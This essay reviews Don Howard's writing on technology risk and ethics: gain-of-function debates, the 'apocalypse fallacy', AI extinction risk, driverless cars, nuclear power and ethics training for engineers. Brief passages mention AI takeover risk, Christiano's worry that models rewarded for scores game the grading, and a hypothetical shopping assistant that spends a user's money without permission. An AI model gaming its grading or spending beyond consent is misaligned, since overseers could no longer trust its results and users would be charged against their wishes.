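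Part of the disagreement was about which accidents to count. American laboratories handling the most dangerous agents had reported no accidental viral infections between 2004 and 2010. In their *Reply* to Fouchier, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) pointed out that the risk could still be above zero. If the true yearly probability is p, the chance of seeing no infection in n laboratory-years is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to about 5% when p is 3/n. The data are therefore consistent with any p from 0 to about 3/n. With 2,044 laboratory-years, that upper limit is 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% they had first used. They added that accidental infections had occurred in laboratories in China, Singapore, Britain, Russia and Taiwan, and that under-reporting is normal.

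In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, Klotz (2015) multiplied a 0.03% chance that an infection would reach the community by a 10% chance that it would then become a pandemic, for an overall chance of 3 in 100,000. Multiplying that by the 140 million deaths he considered possible gives an expected toll of 4,200 deaths.

Howard could reasonably say that he predicted this, since experts with opposing views on the research produced wildly different numbers, and Fouchier was assessing work like his own. Lipsitch and Inglesby shared the second worry and wanted people with no personal stake to direct the assessment. But the exchange was useful because both sides gave explicit numbers, which readers can check much more fully than words like "low" or "unacceptable". Readers can see that the sides disagree about whether bacterial infections are evidence about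 viruses, and about how to treat a clean record. Further evidence could help answer both questions.

The benefits are hard to estimate too. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015), the microbiologist Ronald Atlas argued that nobody can quantify the benefits of basic research because nobody can predict its breakthroughs. Lipsitch and Inglesby had a good answer. The money could pay for other influenza research, which might also have unforeseen benefits, so such benefits are a reason to do science but not to do these particular experiments. The experiments have to offer something that safer work does not. Defenders of the experiments say they did, since only making the virus could prove that a few mutations were enough to let H5N1 spread between mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted the proof but saw no sign that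 it had changed how governments prepared for H5N1, and some countries had already been stockpiling vaccine.

The American government resumed funding in December 2017 under a new framework for reviewing such projects, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts. Howard's two co-authors, Imperiale and Casadevall (2020), later wrote in *Rethinking Gain-of-Function Experiments in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic* that the pandemic had validated some arguments of both camps and that scientists needed to rethink their approach to these experiments.

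### The apocalypse fallacy

Howard calls one error in this debate the "apocalypse fallacy". People commit it when they give a barely possible catastrophe such enormous weight that it overrides every other consideration. Since any innovation might conceivably lead to catastrophe, Howard says, this reasoning would lead to the absurd conclusion that it is best to do nothing.

If the loss is infinite, the calculation does break down, though not quite in the way he describes. Any nonzero probability of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss. But doing nothing also carries some chance of catastrophe. A society that abandons vaccine research, for instance, might face a plague it cannot stop. Every option then has an infinite expected loss, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer any of them, including inaction.

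A finite loss, by contrast, counts for less as it becomes less probable. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, a probability of one in a million means 8,000 expected deaths, and one in a billion means 8. Eight expected deaths could easily be worth accepting for a technology that saves thousands of lives. So an analyst can include human extinction in a calculation without letting it decide every case.

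Howard's worry applies again if the analyst also counts people who would never be born. Suppose extinction would prevent 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then means an expected loss of 100,000 lives, and the answer depends on whether the true chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion. For an unprecedented event, hardly anyone can tell those apart. This is the best case for Howard's view, because the arithmetic is sound but rests on a number that nobody has good grounds for. Someone who thinks a catastrophe has, say, a 5% chance of happening may be wrong but has not committed the fallacy.

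The Franck Report, Howard's own model of responsible action, is awkward for him here because it warned of a catastrophe without precedent. When Franck's committee finished it in June 1945, nobody had tested an atomic bomb, and there had been no nuclear arms race to take data from. By the standard of the 2014 post, the committee's probabilities would have been "pure fiction".

The best reply is that the committee thought an arms race was likely, so it was not arguing from a tiny probability. It also explained step by step how the race would come about and proposed a specific alternative. Part of the forecast proved correct, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, close to the committee's estimate. This reply answers the objection to the Franck Report, but it also means that a warning can be responsible without data on past cases if it explains well how the harm would come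 about.

### Howard on the risks of AI

In 2017 the entrepreneur Elon Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI posed an "existential risk". Howard replied in a post called *Apocalyptomania* that people are very bad at forecasting technology. He cited a 1937 report commissioned by President Roosevelt that missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and computers, although the scientific basis for nearly all such developments already existed. He then gave his own forecast that AI would continue to consist of systems built for particular tasks, because market demand was for such systems and "no one" was trying to build a universal AI.

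That was wrong even in 2017. OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded two years earlier, described its mission as building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Howard's examples of specialised AI included a program for the board game Go, which he credited to Microsoft. DeepMind, a Google company whose stated mission was to "solve intelligence", had actually built it. Later developments also contradicted the forecast. By 2026 a single commercial model could write software, prove mathematical theorems and carry out tasks on the web.

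Howard returned to the subject in the summer of 2023 with *AI vs The Bomb*, which appears to be his latest public comment on it. He was responding to a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of several AI companies and by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Howard now acknowledged that developers talked about AGI as their goal, but said none of them had the faintest idea what it meant. He rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, arguing that scientists understand how blast, fallout and nuclear winter kill people, whereas there is no scientific basis for predicting that AI could lead to human extinction.

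This argument is better than the one from 2017 because Howard asks for a mechanism. But nuclear winter, which he calls by far the worst effect, was first proposed in the 1980s, and Franck's committee gave its warning without it. It is also not reassuring that developers cannot say exactly what they are building, whereas the Manhattan Project physicists knew what a bomb was for and could reason about what it would do.

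Howard preferred the European Union's AI Act, which he said came from carefully identifying specific risks. He wrote as if it were already law, but the European Parliament had only agreed on its negotiating position, and the Act did not enter into force until August 2024. The EU's 2025 code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models requires developers who sign it to assess risks including loss of control. Regulators working in the way he recommended therefore included a version of the danger he had dismissed.

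In his 2017 post Howard also said that fear of an AI apocalypse distracts people from present problems such as autonomous weapons, predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance. Those problems are real, but not everyone who fears an AI takeover is relying on a tiny probability. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has warned that the risk of a takeover is substantial. One worry is that models rewarded for high scores may learn to game the grading instead of helping people. Christiano could be wrong about the size of the risk, but his warning is closer in form to the Franck Report than to the apocalypse fallacy, because he is not warning of a barely possible event and researchers can study the process he is worried about.

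Howard himself answers the point about distraction when he discusses settling space. Critics say it would take resources away from fighting global warming, and he replies that it is "not a zero-sum game". The same could be true of work on AI takeover and work on surveillance.

### A responsibility to build

Someone who looks only for harms will tend to conclude that scientists should hold back. In *Whence and W(h)ither Technology Ethics*, Howard (2021) traces his field's emphasis on risk and harm to several historical sources, including the environmental crisis, the Vietnam War and the field's origins in continental European philosophy. In his writing on particular technologies, he often argues that failing to build something can also be wrong.

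His bluntest example is a post on driverless cars from late 2013. About 1.24 million people were dying on the world's roads each year, and another 20 to 50 million were injured. Howard expected driverless cars to cut these numbers almost to zero, because most accidents come from drunk, tired, distracted or badly trained drivers. He also expected them to give blind and disabled people more independence. He wrote that dragging your feet when you could bring this about would leave "blood on your hands".

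He has a sensible test for such machines. Saldana, in *Don Howard on Robot Ethics*, quotes him as saying that autonomous systems will fail, and that what matters is whether they fail more or less often than humans do. But the evidence at the time did not support his confidence. Google's cars had then driven a little over 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident, while American drivers cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. An accident-free record over so short a distance is almost no evidence about the rate of deaths. Howard also wrote that the change would have no serious negative effects other than a minimal economic cost, which overlooks people who drive for a living. Four years later he listed technological unemployment among the real problems of AI.

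Howard also applies this comparison with human performance to war. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (Howard, 2022) opposes a total ban and argues that greater autonomy could bring moral gains. He would build on Article 36 of Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to review whether new weapons comply with the law of war.

Nuclear power is his most detailed example. In *The Moral Imperative of Green Nuclear Energy Production*, Howard (2020) argues that the world must stop using fossil fuels by 2065 and that only a rapid expansion of nuclear power can guarantee this. Wind and solar power vary with the weather, and at the prices he used, storing one day's output of a large power station in batteries would cost $10.5 billion. He insists that people judge nuclear power against the alternatives, not against a world without risk. For example, nuclear waste stays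 dangerous for a very long time but decays, while the heavy metals in coal ash remain toxic forever.

Howard acknowledges that this is a cost-benefit argument. He repeats some of his old doubts about measuring happiness and counting future generations, then concludes that the choice is "really that simple". He also relies on the kind of estimate he had attacked in 2014. To show that buried waste is safe, he cites a Finnish company's calculation that, over 10,000 years, a leaking canister would give the worst-affected people an annual radiation dose about equal to that from eating two bananas. The company had no 10,000-year record to base this on. If he accepts the calculation because it rests on known physics and geology, he should judge other estimates of rare events by the same standard. His case against renewables also depends on a forecast that batteries will not improve quickly enough.

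Howard adds an argument from virtue ethics, which starts from good character traits instead of rules or outcomes. Courage lies between rashness, which ignores risk, and timidity, which exaggerates it until nobody can act. He suggests that opponents of nuclear power are timid, but admits that they would call themselves prudent. To decide who is right, we need to know roughly how big the risk is, and we can't learn that from an account of courage.

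## Ethics in technical education and at work

Virtue ethics also holds that people learn to act well through practice. Aristotle thought that people become brave by doing brave things, much as builders learn by building. On that view, a single course on rules is poor preparation. Rules cover the cases their writers thought of, and an engineer has to notice that a situation raises a moral question before she can look up the rule for it. She may then have to speak up while everyone around her wants to move on, which is easier for someone who has done it before.

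Howard has tried to give young scientists some of this practice. His University of Notre Dame profile lists workshops on science and ethics for physics undergraduates on research placements, with no mention of their length or what the students gained. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds research, paid for the workshops and for his main training project, which was for doctoral students.

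### Training doctoral students

Notre Dame's Reilly Center won the grant for this project, Social Responsibilities of Researchers, in 2013, with Howard as lead investigator. The fullest account is *Design and Assessment of the Social Responsibilities of Researchers' Graduate Training Program* by Bourgeois (2017), the philosopher who ran the project. Each cohort had 15 students from the natural sciences, engineering and social sciences. Most had not yet begun their dissertations, so they could still change their research in response to what they learned. They received $1,400 and three course credits. Bourgeois dates the first cohort to 2014, but the University of Notre Dame was still inviting applications for it in January 2015, in *Reilly Center to train STEM PhD students in social responsibilities* (2015).

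The year began with a week-long, 45-hour "boot camp". Students discussed ethical theory and virtue ethics, practised explaining their work to the public, and studied cases such as the atomic scientists' movement. They also met Notre Dame researchers who already worked with people outside the university. One was a biologist who studied polluted run-off with local farmers. Each student then designed and carried out a project, and the group met about five times a term.

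One student was researching antibiotic resistance. Most antibiotics in the United States go to livestock, and resistance most often develops there, so he needed to understand farmers and the officials who regulate them as well as hospitals, where it had seemed obvious his work would matter. He ended up giving a public talk on how policy, medicine and research are connected, which he had not known before he joined. Another student wrote a framework for ethical research in conflict zones and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. An engineer turned her findings into a phone app that helps people build safer footbridges in developing countries.

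These exercises suit a virtue approach because the students practised on their own research. It is much less clear whether the programme made them more responsible. Students took seven tests before the programme, at the end and a year later, and doctoral students outside it took the same tests for comparison. The tests measured, among other things, how central moral principles were to students' identity and how confident students were of getting things done. By 2017 only the first cohort had finished, and its results were not statistically significant.

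This is unsurprising with such small groups. A comparison of two groups of 15 can reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, enough to lift an average student above roughly 84% of the others. Few ethics courses could have so large an effect. Bourgeois expected to collect 135 sets of answers by testing three cohorts three times each, but they would come from only 45 people.

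Student feedback was very positive, but only nine students completed the survey. Two-thirds of them said the programme had been at least well worth the effort, and all would probably or definitely recommend it. The programme had also selected applicants partly for their interest in the social relevance of their work, and one student called the programme a "mark of legitimacy" for that interest. It may therefore do more for people who already have that interest than for others.

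The choice of tests is also a little odd for a programme that teaches virtue ethics. One, the Defining Issues Test, rates people highest if they reason from universal principles, which is different from having good habits. None of the seven tests recorded what students did in their laboratories.

A second NSF grant, of $410,340, paid for a comparison with a leadership programme in the university's Graduate School. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame Graduate School and Reilly Center win NSF grant*, Howard was a co-investigator, and the plan was to combine the best of both programmes. The resulting programme, Leadership Advancing Socially Engaged Research, teaches doctoral students for about 80 hours over a year. John Lubker, an associate dean, writes that these programmes have improved moral judgement, self-efficacy, integrity and character, but gives no figures.

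Bourgeois also wrote a chapter on virtue ethics and researchers' responsibilities for *Science, Technology, and Virtues*, edited by Ratti and Stapleford (2021). According to the University of Notre Dame's *Mark Bourgeois*, the chapter describes "a deep notion of social responsibility" and a training programme for it.

Any benefit may be temporary. In a different project, summarised in a National Science Foundation award record, people who studied material on social responsibility in addition to a standard online course in research ethics scored higher on ethical sensitivity than those who took only the standard course, but the gain disappeared over time. This is evidence against short courses, though it does not show that a year of practice would do better.

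### Howard and Vallor on civic virtue

Howard does not think training good individuals is enough. In 2017 he commented on Vallor's book *Technology and the Virtues* at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. The book draws on Aristotelian, Buddhist and Confucian ethics to describe the character traits people need to live well with new technology. Howard proposed adding civic virtues, the traits that make someone a good member of a political or professional community. He had in mind the communities of people who make, market, buy and regulate technology.

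Howard emphasized a virtue he named "Socratism", the habit of regularly questioning a community's aims and practices. The questioning is meant to keep the community's work directed at the goods its practice exists to provide and at the good of the larger society. An engineering team with this habit would sometimes ask whether a feature is worth building, as well as whether it works.

Howard's references include the State Department's Dissent Channel, which lets American diplomats object to policy in writing. He presumably saw it as a way for an institution to make questioning normal. But an official channel does not guarantee that objections will be welcome. In January 2017 about 1,000 people signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and the White House press secretary responded that they could get with the programme or go.

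Vallor welcomed the proposal and said she had already begun sketching a book along similar lines. She agreed that individual self-improvement would not be enough to manage technologies that operate across whole continents. But she asked whether an organisation can have virtues. A company that consistently acts with courage might simply have courageous employees and executives. Most virtue traditions also require the right beliefs, feelings and motives, and it is unclear whether a company has any. She was unsure how to resolve this.

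Howard can probably leave open the metaphysical question of whether a company has a character of its own. Either way, a company can hold meetings where staff question a project's purpose, and can protect those who do. The practical side of Vallor's question is harder to avoid. If a company behaves well only when its pay, promotions and lines of authority allow it, training its employees may achieve little.

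### Ethics in a company's everyday work

In *The Good News about Technology Ethics*, an essay published by AI and Faith and apparently written around the start of 2020, Howard recalls that industry in the 1970s regarded ethics as "just a way of telling us what we can't do". He wants companies and regulators to make ethics part of their everyday workflow, so that ethical competence becomes "part of the business plan, as it were". He contrasts this with "carping philosophers" scolding industry from outside and with companies occasionally flying in a consultant.

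Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology, is also uneasy about visiting experts. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Token Ethicists and Non-existent Moral Communities* (2019), he imagines someone saying that everything else looks good and asking for the results from the "ethics lab". Ethics then becomes one more test to pass at the end, when changing the design is expensive.

To see how the three arrangements differ, suppose an AI team is building a personal assistant that can spend its user's money. The team must decide when the assistant should ask permission.

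- **Outside critics:** The team releases the assistant without any request for permission. Months later a philosopher writes about a man with dementia whose assistant has bought him dozens of subscriptions. The company then adds a confirmation step.
- **A visiting consultant:** She comes in March and recommends confirmation for any purchase over $50. In June the team lets the assistant sign up for free trials, which cost nothing that day but start charging a month later. Her rule does not cover them, and she is no longer there to notice.
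- **Howard's arrangement:** The engineer who writes the free-trial feature sees the gap herself, because asking who might be hurt is part of every design review. A tester plays the part of a confused user. The product manager decides that the assistant must ask before agreeing to anything that could ever lead to a charge, and records the reason so that a later team does not remove the step.

Howard's arrangement works best here because the people who know about each change are also the ones looking for harm. But suppose the company pays the product manager a bonus for completed purchases. Every request for permission loses a few sales, so she has a reason to find the risk acceptable. The philosopher and the consultant have no such bonus. When ethics is everyone's job, each person may also assume that someone else has done it. Outside critics are therefore more useful than Howard's description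 of them suggests.

### What ethics teaching changes

Howard's arrangement also depends on engineers who care about the public, and their education may make them care less. eCampus News (2014) reported that the sociologist Erin Cech first surveyed engineering students in 2003 and continued as they went through their courses. She found that they left college less concerned about public welfare than when they arrived. Her sample had more than 300 students at four American institutions, and the result held at all four. NSPE's *Does Engineering School Lower Student Concern for Public Welfare?* (2014) describes the institutions as a large state school, an elite technical school, a private liberal arts college and an engineering-only college.

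Cech attributes the decline to a "culture of disengagement" in engineering education. That is plausible, but the study followed only engineering students, and students in other subjects might have changed in the same way, so it cannot show that engineering courses were the cause. The students also started college more than twenty years ago, but later studies have generally found that undergraduates' sense of social responsibility stays flat or declines. There is little reason to think the usual teaching strengthens it.

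In a pilot survey that Cech and Finelli report in *Training Watchdog Engineers*, fewer than a quarter of working engineers had learned about their responsibilities to public welfare in their engineering education. About 72% agreed that technical skills are more valuable than social skills in science and engineering. A master's student told the researchers that engineering was "neutral" and that what mattered was how people used it.

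Engineers who do receive training in public welfare seem more willing to intervene. In Cech and Finelli's *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning*, 120 American engineers imagined working on a phone camera and read one of four versions of a dilemma, assigned at random. In one version, a supervisor had falsified data on whether the camera's materials were toxic. Engineers who remembered undergraduate training in public welfare were less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work. They were also less uncomfortable about reporting it and less worried that colleagues would respect them less. But the researchers did not assign the training at random, and engineers who already cared about public welfare may have chosen more ethics classes or remembered them better.

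In *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, Goldenkoff and Cech report on a later survey of real behaviour among more than 500 engineers. Those with training were 30% more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and 52% more likely to have taken action. If both figures refer to all the engineers surveyed, trained engineers who noticed an issue were only about 17% more likely to act on it (1.52 ÷ 1.30 ≈ 1.17), and more than half of the difference in action would come from noticing more. This fits the idea that moral perception needs training, but it also suggests that getting people to act is harder than getting them to notice.

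Cech and the engineering professor Cynthia Finelli designed a course at the University of Michigan to help with that part. In the Michigan Engineering interview *Educating people-first engineers* (2024), they justify the course much as Howard would, by pointing out that engineers are often the only people who know enough to ask how a technology affects the public. Cech gives another reason in the Institute for Social Concerns' *Cultivating Public Responsibility in Engineering Students* (2021), which is that engineers owe the public something in exchange for their monopoly on whole areas of knowledge and practice. This argument applies to the profession as a whole, unlike Howard's analogy with an off-duty medic.

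The course met for two hours a week over seven weeks. Students wrote newspaper opinion pieces about technologies that worried them, learned about legal protections for whistleblowers, and planned how they would respond to examples of wrongdoing. Cech and Finelli (2025), in *Learning to be Public Welfare Watchdogs*, surveyed the 16 students before and after the course. The students became significantly more worried about the effects of technology on privacy and security. Most other answers moved in the intended direction, but not significantly, and there was no comparison group. Cech and Finelli suggest that a compulsory course might have larger effects, since students who chose this one probably cared already. It could equally have smaller effects, because unwilling students might resist it.

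Erhardt Graeff has met that resistance as a teacher at Olin College of Engineering, one of the institutions in Cech's study. His *Civic Virtue among Engineers* (2025) sorts his students' reactions to ethics teaching into four kinds. Some are so appalled by what engineers have done that they no longer want to be engineers. Others think ethics matters but has nothing to do with the engineering they want to do. Others say that nobody can anticipate misuse and that progress requires accepting it. The rest want to build technology ethically and ask whether anyone will pay them to do it. Graeff counts only this last reaction as a success, and a minor one, and says most students have one of the others. This is one teacher's impression, not a survey, but it suggests that a course built around engineering disasters can discourage students from taking responsibility.

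Graeff has had more success with practice. An anti-trafficking organisation asked a team at a student-run clinic he advises to build a program that would collect images from websites known to advertise trafficked women. The students started with the technical problems, but Graeff encouraged them to learn about sex work as well. They found that the organisation would pass sex workers' data to the police without ensuring the women's safety. They refused to build the program, explained why in a detailed letter, and held an event to tell other students about it. Afterwards they felt they had failed, because they had not helped anyone.

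### When incentives oppose the training

Graeff's students risked a partnership but not their salaries, and working engineers often face more pressure. In research summarised by Cech and Finelli, nearly one in four engineers found it difficult to balance professional ethics with their employer's demands, and 7% of engineers in another study had left a job mainly because of an ethical dilemma. Many thought resistance was usually too risky. The Michigan course's designers evidently don't expect good intentions to be enough, since two of its seven weeks cover such obstacles, including workplace ethics training designed mainly to avoid lawsuits.

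Training can probably still improve the many small decisions that no manager examines. An engineer who spots the free-trial problem early can fix it in an afternoon with little effect on anyone's bonus. Training is much less likely to stop a profitable product. Someone needs the authority to delay a release, and employees who object need protection. IEEE's code of ethics commits members not to retaliate against people who report violations, but it does not bind their employers. Howard's proposal would be stronger if it specified who could overrule a product team and how that person would be paid.

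### Company money for ethics centres

Howard also welcomes companies as funders of ethics research. Shortly before he wrote his essay, Notre Dame had opened its Technology Ethics Center, which planned as many as fifteen appointments. He expected a large endowment from a well-known technology firm he did not name. The firm was almost certainly IBM, which in 2020 committed $20 million over ten years to a new Technology Ethics Lab at Notre Dame. That is $2 million a year, nearly five times the university's entire second NSF grant.

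The obvious objection is that a company can buy a better reputation this way without changing its products, and that researchers who hope for more money will go easy on the donor. The donor can get this result without interfering, by funding people who already like its technology. Howard was defending driverless cars years before the centre existed, so his optimism is not evidence that company money changed his mind. But a company might well prefer to fund someone with his outlook than a more critical philosopher. Winner thought that philosophers were also vulnerable to flattery, because they find it "gratifying to find that anyone cares about what they think".

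Howard does not answer this objection directly in the essay, but his history of the field suggests a reply. The critics of the 1970s were independent, and hardly anyone in industry listened to them. He sees corporate support as a sign that companies are now listening. In 2019 Google set up an advisory council on AI ethics and closed it within two weeks, after a controversy over its members. Howard thinks even this attempt showed that Google's leaders recognised the need to engage with ethics. The attempt is weak evidence, because a company concerned only with its reputation might have done the same. Better evidence would be a company that changed its products after a centre it funded publicly criticised them, and that continued to fund the centre.

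The terms of a gift also matter, because a company cannot easily take back an endowment, whereas a fixed-term commitment gives researchers a reason to keep the donor happy. If IBM has kept to its original terms, its money will run out in about 2030, so by late 2026 the lab's staff already have reason to think about renewal.
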